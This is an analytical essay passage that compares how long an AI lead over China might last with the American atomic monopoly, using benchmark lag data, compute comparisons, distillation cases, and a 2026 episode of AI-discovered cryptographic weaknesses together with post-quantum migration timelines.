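Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nobody can withhold an essential ingredient of AI. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Compute is the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and more efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay the technology's spread, but they think governments should decide how to use the extra time and not expect to stop the spread.

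Their third point, which bears most directly on how long a lead would last, is that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, a lead in AI would not end on a single date, as the American atomic monopoly did on 29 August 1949. A country might be ahead in some uses and behind in others, and a slightly older model might be good enough for most of them.

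The history of the monopoly only partly supports this contrast. The number and quality of a country's bombs also mattered, and the Soviet Union did not have a usable stockpile until years after its first test.

The first country to invent a general-purpose technology may not be the first to benefit from it. Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that such technologies take years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a state's ability to adopt them often matters more than its ability to invent them. If a leader develops a new AI system a year before its rival, but takes five years to put it to use across its army and industry while the rival takes three, the rival will be using it fully a year before the leader.

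Hatz found that scholars generally agree, for much the same reason, that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race. But she defends comparisons with nuclear history because they give people precise terms for rivalry, such as deterrence and stability. She also argues that they make radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments seriously considered international control of the atom in the 1940s. Estimating the length of a lead requires AI to resemble the bomb more closely than either of these uses does, so her defence gives little support for applying the figure of four years directly to AI.

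Horowitz and Kahn accept one possible exception, which is that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, though they call it an ambiguous and unproven concept. They therefore disagree with Aschenbrenner less about what such a system could do than about whether to plan for it.

### Leads in a single ability

Much of this argument assumes a general system that can do every kind of research, including AI research. Superhuman narrow AI is better than any human expert at one kind of task, such as codebreaking, but lacks general ability. A lead in one narrow ability should usually be less dangerous and easier to end.

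A codebreaking system does not design its own successor, so it does not make its owner's progress faster and faster. The rival can also end the lead either by building a similar system or by changing its codes. Changing codes may be much faster if the rival knows that its codes are no longer safe, so the leader has to keep its success secret and avoid using the information in ways that would reveal it. A narrow lead can therefore last for years while it stays secret but end within months of being discovered.

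Even Aschenbrenner accepts that a country can fall behind in one or two military technologies and make up for it with others. Katzke and Futerman similarly conclude that if AI progress is gradual, whether narrow or general, other states would see the leader pulling ahead and have time to copy it or interfere, and the technology would meanwhile spread across borders.

The film-maker and technology writer Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukrainian makers of AI-guided drones now update their products every few weeks, working directly with front-line units. A lead in one piece of software may not last much longer than that. The drones' ingredients, including chips, explosives and freely available AI models, are already widespread and easy to hide, unlike the plants that make material for nuclear weapons. Ferguson still expects large powers to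 keep an advantage, because they can build far more drones and the data centres to direct them.

Two kinds of narrow system could matter much more than the rest. A system that could reliably find submarines would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A system that was superhuman only at AI research could speed up work on every other kind of AI, so its owner might soon have a general system too.

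## How quickly rivals in AI have caught up so far

American companies have built nearly all of the best AI models since 2023, and Chinese companies are their closest foreign rivals. The gap between them is the best evidence so far on how long a lead in AI lasts, although it concerns current models rather than the superintelligence that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner write about.

### How far behind the rivals are

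Researchers usually measure a lag in AI by giving models the same tests and checking when the leader first did as well as the rival's newest model. The tracker that yaroslavvb (2026) describes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the formula

gap = D − T,

where D is the release date of an open-weight model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them and sell access. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open with closed models is much the same as comparing China with the United States. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

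Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines results from dozens of standard tests into a single index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. The latest results in its *Open-weight models*, which cover single skills, show a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

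In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the best models that American companies had released.

| Comparison | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
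| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | April 2026 | about 8 months | NIST |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, general ability | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

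The choice of tests probably explains much of the spread in estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions the public can't see, but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

Different tests of the same model can also give very different results. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A week later the British and American governments released their own tests of its hacking ability (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).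 Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The governments' tests deserve more weight, because a developer can choose which results to publish, but those tests covered only hacking.

The gap looks smaller when measured in percentages. In April, Stanford University's AI Index described it as "effectively closed" because the top American model led by 2.7 per cent (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

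Even a small gap in scores can take months to close, and the size of the gap depends on the scale used. In yaroslavvb's data for June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, a gap of 15 per cent. That same month, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 6 per cent.

Most of the lags measured in months are between four and eight months long. The true lag is probably in the upper half of that range, since open models do worse on private tests. A seven-month lag would be a seventh as long as the Soviet Union's 49-month lag.

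### What helps rivals catch up

Any given level of AI ability soon becomes much cheaper to reach. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold.

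Chinese developers need such savings because they have much less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch's 13-fold figure is for the cost of using a model, but suppose the cost of developing one fell equally fast. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget could then afford to match today's best model after

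log 10 / log 13 ≈ 0.9 years,

or about 11 months. Most of the measured lags are shorter than this. Either development costs fall even faster than that, or the Chinese companies have found other ways to make up for their smaller budgets.

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models on a large scale through fake accounts. It is hard to establish how many months this saved them, because these companies also have able researchers of their own. It is just as hard to establish how much time Klaus Fuchs's spying saved the Soviet Union. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

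Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. A company can't easily sell a model's answers to the public while keeping them from its rivals, but it can keep the model to itself. If the leading companies increasingly use their best models only internally, rivals will have less to learn from.

There is much less public evidence about stolen weights. The best-known leak was of Meta's first LLaMA model, whose weights appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers. Because Meta was already sharing the model, this was not a theft from a closely guarded laboratory. A successful theft might stay secret for years, though. The American public learned about Fuchs's spying only after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

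### What could lengthen the lead

The shortage of compute may matter more in future. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, estimates that it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

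Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. This comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't show the ratio between the two countries' total compute. But the gap makes it unlikely that a Chinese company could soon match the largest American training runs at a single site, however good its researchers were.

Faster research could widen the capability gap between the leader and its rivals even if the time lag stays the same. In November 2026 OpenAI published records of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR analysed the records in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual relation between compute and loss implies that the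 fall should have slowed.

If all AI research had sped up by the same factor, a rival seven months behind would be missing what used to be 49 months of progress, which happens to be the length of the atomic monopoly. This assumes that no ideas leak and that useful ability rises in proportion to the fall in loss. METR's figures do not establish the second assumption, and they come from one company.

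It is also unclear how much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research. OpenAI wrote only that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Mainly because of this estimate, the group now expected AI to replace the best human researchers much sooner than it had previously forecast. The estimate supports the view that AI research can speed itself up, but an outside estimate for one laboratory is weak evidence that research would accelerate so much that rivals could never catch up.

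It isn't yet clear from the measured lags whether the lead is growing. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Epoch's estimates of the lag in single skills in autumn 2026 are longer than its estimate of the general lag for the spring. But the single-skill and general estimates come from different tests, and open models may be weaker at hacking than at other things.

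### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about what resembles a superhuman narrow capability. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Human experts had missed these weaknesses, which had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The models are probably general, but the separate findings show how a lead in a single ability might end.

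Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to take too much computing power to solve. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that designers can often prove that breaking a code efficiently would require solving a particular problem efficiently, but they can't prove that the problem is hard. A country that secretly learned to solve one of these problems could read messages that others believed were safe.

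AI had already produced weaker results of this kind. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The HAWK attack took one researcher and an AI model 60 hours.

It is still uncertain whether the newer discovery is useful for spying. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that nobody has disclosed whether the flaws break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. It is also not public whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. If so, the discovery cannot be used yet, because no quantum computer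 is large enough.

Comments from the British government suggest that a state could eventually use the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, but said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

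#### How soon others might find the same weaknesses

Two companies made the discovery independently, so neither had a monopoly on it for long. Because they said only that it happened "in recent months", the lag between them is unknown. They also warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

Chinese models can already help find flaws in new encryption designs. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China, who collected 556 security findings on new Chinese encryption proposals. Chinese models helped discover 63 of them, including 25 that the researchers rated critical, and a model from Z.ai contributed to 56 of the 63. The proposals were experimental and had been public for about two months, so finding flaws in them was probably much easier than finding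 one in a standard that experts had studied for decades.

If Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in the autumn of 2026, a rough guess is that a Chinese laboratory would find them between the spring and the end of 2027. Chinese models were measured at six or seven months behind released models in cyber capabilities, and they might be as much as a year behind unreleased ones. The discovery could come sooner, since discoveries depend partly on luck, or much later if this one needed an unusual amount of compute.

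The announcement may itself have helped rivals catch up sooner. Like Hiroshima, it proved that something was possible, and a laboratory has more reason to fund a search for a weakness it knows exists. Defensive measures can also reveal where to look. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list of algorithms in an American government advisory that some widely used elliptic-curve codes, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less sure the list showed this, because the government's older guidance already favoured the alternatives.

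*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256. The move may have been a precaution, but a rival could take it as a clue, much as the Soviets may have learned something from the sentence that Groves cut from the Smyth Report.

#### How soon the targets will change their codes

The window will also close as the targets move to post-quantum cryptography, new codes that rely on different mathematical problems. Governments began this move years earlier to prepare for quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already replacing its codes.

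The discovery made the move to quantum-resistant encryption more urgent. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of America's most sensitive systems to speed up. The agency's plan already had a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight technology companies backed the call the same day (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). NIST (2026) then urged organizations to accelerate "aggressively", starting with the systems most at risk.

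Some organizations will change much sooner than others. The British date and the American government dates in the table come from timetables set before the discovery became public. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the American timetable in October, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives its main dates. The new date for Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, comes from *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

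| Systems | Planned completion | Time from 5 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | first half of 2027 | up to 7 months | Anthropic |
| Cloudflare's | 2027, brought forward from 2029 | up to 13 months | BagheeraAltered |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | end of 2030 | 4 years 1 month | Martin |
| US federal systems, main milestones | 2030 and 2031 | about 4 to 5 years | EconoTimes |
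| All systems that follow NIST's standards | 2035 | about 9 years | EconoTimes |

For any one target, exclusive access ends when a rival finds the weakness or the target changes its codes, whichever comes first. A Chinese laboratory on the assumed schedule would be too late to use the weakness against most of OpenAI's systems, but it would have three years or more to use it against a government office that finished changing its codes in 2030. During those years each side could read the other's unprotected messages, so neither would have a monopoly. The United States therefore had a strong reason to warn people, even though the warning would also prompt its rivals to change their codes.

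Changing codes protects future messages but not those that a spy has already recorded. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Old messages remain worth decrypting for as long as their contents matter. However, Whitehouse says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

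The new codes could also fail. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them, separate from the discovery announced on 5 December. The attack worked only with a quantum computer and with keys far larger than anyone uses, but Anthropic wrote that the result lowered its long-term confidence in that type of code. If AI keeps finding weaknesses, defenders may have to change codes repeatedly, and each discovery could briefly expose them again.

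On these assumptions, exclusive access to most targets would last about a year, a quarter of the length of the atomic monopoly. The estimate is based on a single episode in which the companies chose to report what they had found. A government laboratory could have kept the same discovery secret.

### What today's estimators can see

People estimating the gap between American and Chinese AI today have much better evidence than the CIA did about the Soviet bomb program in 1948. They can download a Chinese model and test it on the day it comes out, whereas American analysts in 1948 had to guess at Soviet reactors from shipments of calcium. But today's estimators still see only what American and Chinese companies release.

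The leading American companies have stronger models than the public can use. The cryptographic discoveries came from such models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. The public may also get a less capable version of a released model. When OpenAI was about to release Astra, it said it would at first limit the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

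The true lag depends on how long each side keeps its models before releasing them:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − rival's delay.

If the measured lag between releases is seven months, but the leader holds its model for five months before release and the rival holds its model for two, the true lag is ten months. If American companies began to wait longer before release, China would appear to catch up even if nothing else had changed. Chinese companies could also hide progress by delaying releases, which would make the lag measured from released models longer than the true lag.

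People inside the American companies know how good their own unreleased models are, but not how good their rivals' are. Gordin found that in the 1940s, people with more secret information tended to expect the atomic monopoly to last longer. An engineer who has used an unreleased American model might similarly overestimate the lead by comparing that model with the best Chinese model already released.

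### Errors of the 1940s that could recur

The CIA put too much trust in its estimate of Soviet uranium, and a forecaster could now make the same mistake with compute, because chips are easier to count than ideas and the American advantage in them is large. The rough calculation from compute budgets alone put rivals 11 months behind, more than twice the four-month lag on Epoch's general index in early 2026.

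Compute could limit how much a rival can use a given ability, as well as when it first reaches it. Soviet uranium reserves mattered more for the size of the eventual arsenal than for the first bomb. Similarly, a Chinese company might train a model as good as an American one but have enough chips to run only a fraction as many copies. That would matter a great deal if copies of the model were doing the research. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss compute because Chinese models have kept up so far.

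A second danger is assuming that the follower will take as long as the leader did. The CIA did this when it took its date for the first Soviet reactor and added 31½ months, the time the Americans had needed to get from their first reactor to their first bomb. The usual measure of the AI lag is also based on the leader's past. A model that is four months behind has reached the level the leader reached four months ago, but it may take more or less than four months to reach the leader's present level.

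On Epoch's index, the average gap of four months in early 2026 corresponded to eight points, so the leaders were gaining about two points a month. Since April 2024, they had averaged about 1.25 points a month. A rival improving at that slower pace would need more than six months to make up eight points, while one gaining four points a month would need only two. The American interval did fit the Soviet programme when counted from the right date, so the method can work. But a forecaster needs to know both the rival's starting point and its speed, and companies now conceal both.

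Vague milestones are already causing confusion about AI, as they did when forecasters left unclear whether they meant a first Soviet bomb or an arsenal. In the same month of 2026, Stanford found the gap "effectively closed" and CAISI found it to be eight months, because Stanford compared scores and CAISI compared dates. Neither finding shows when a rival could automate its own AI research or break a government's codes, which would require separate forecasts.

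Warnings about hacking have the same weakness. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, put the timeline for AI-enabled attacks at "not years, it is months". In August, more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Both warnings may be right, but without a specific event and date, officials and companies could repeat them in 2027, just as American forecasters were still saying "five years" in 1949.
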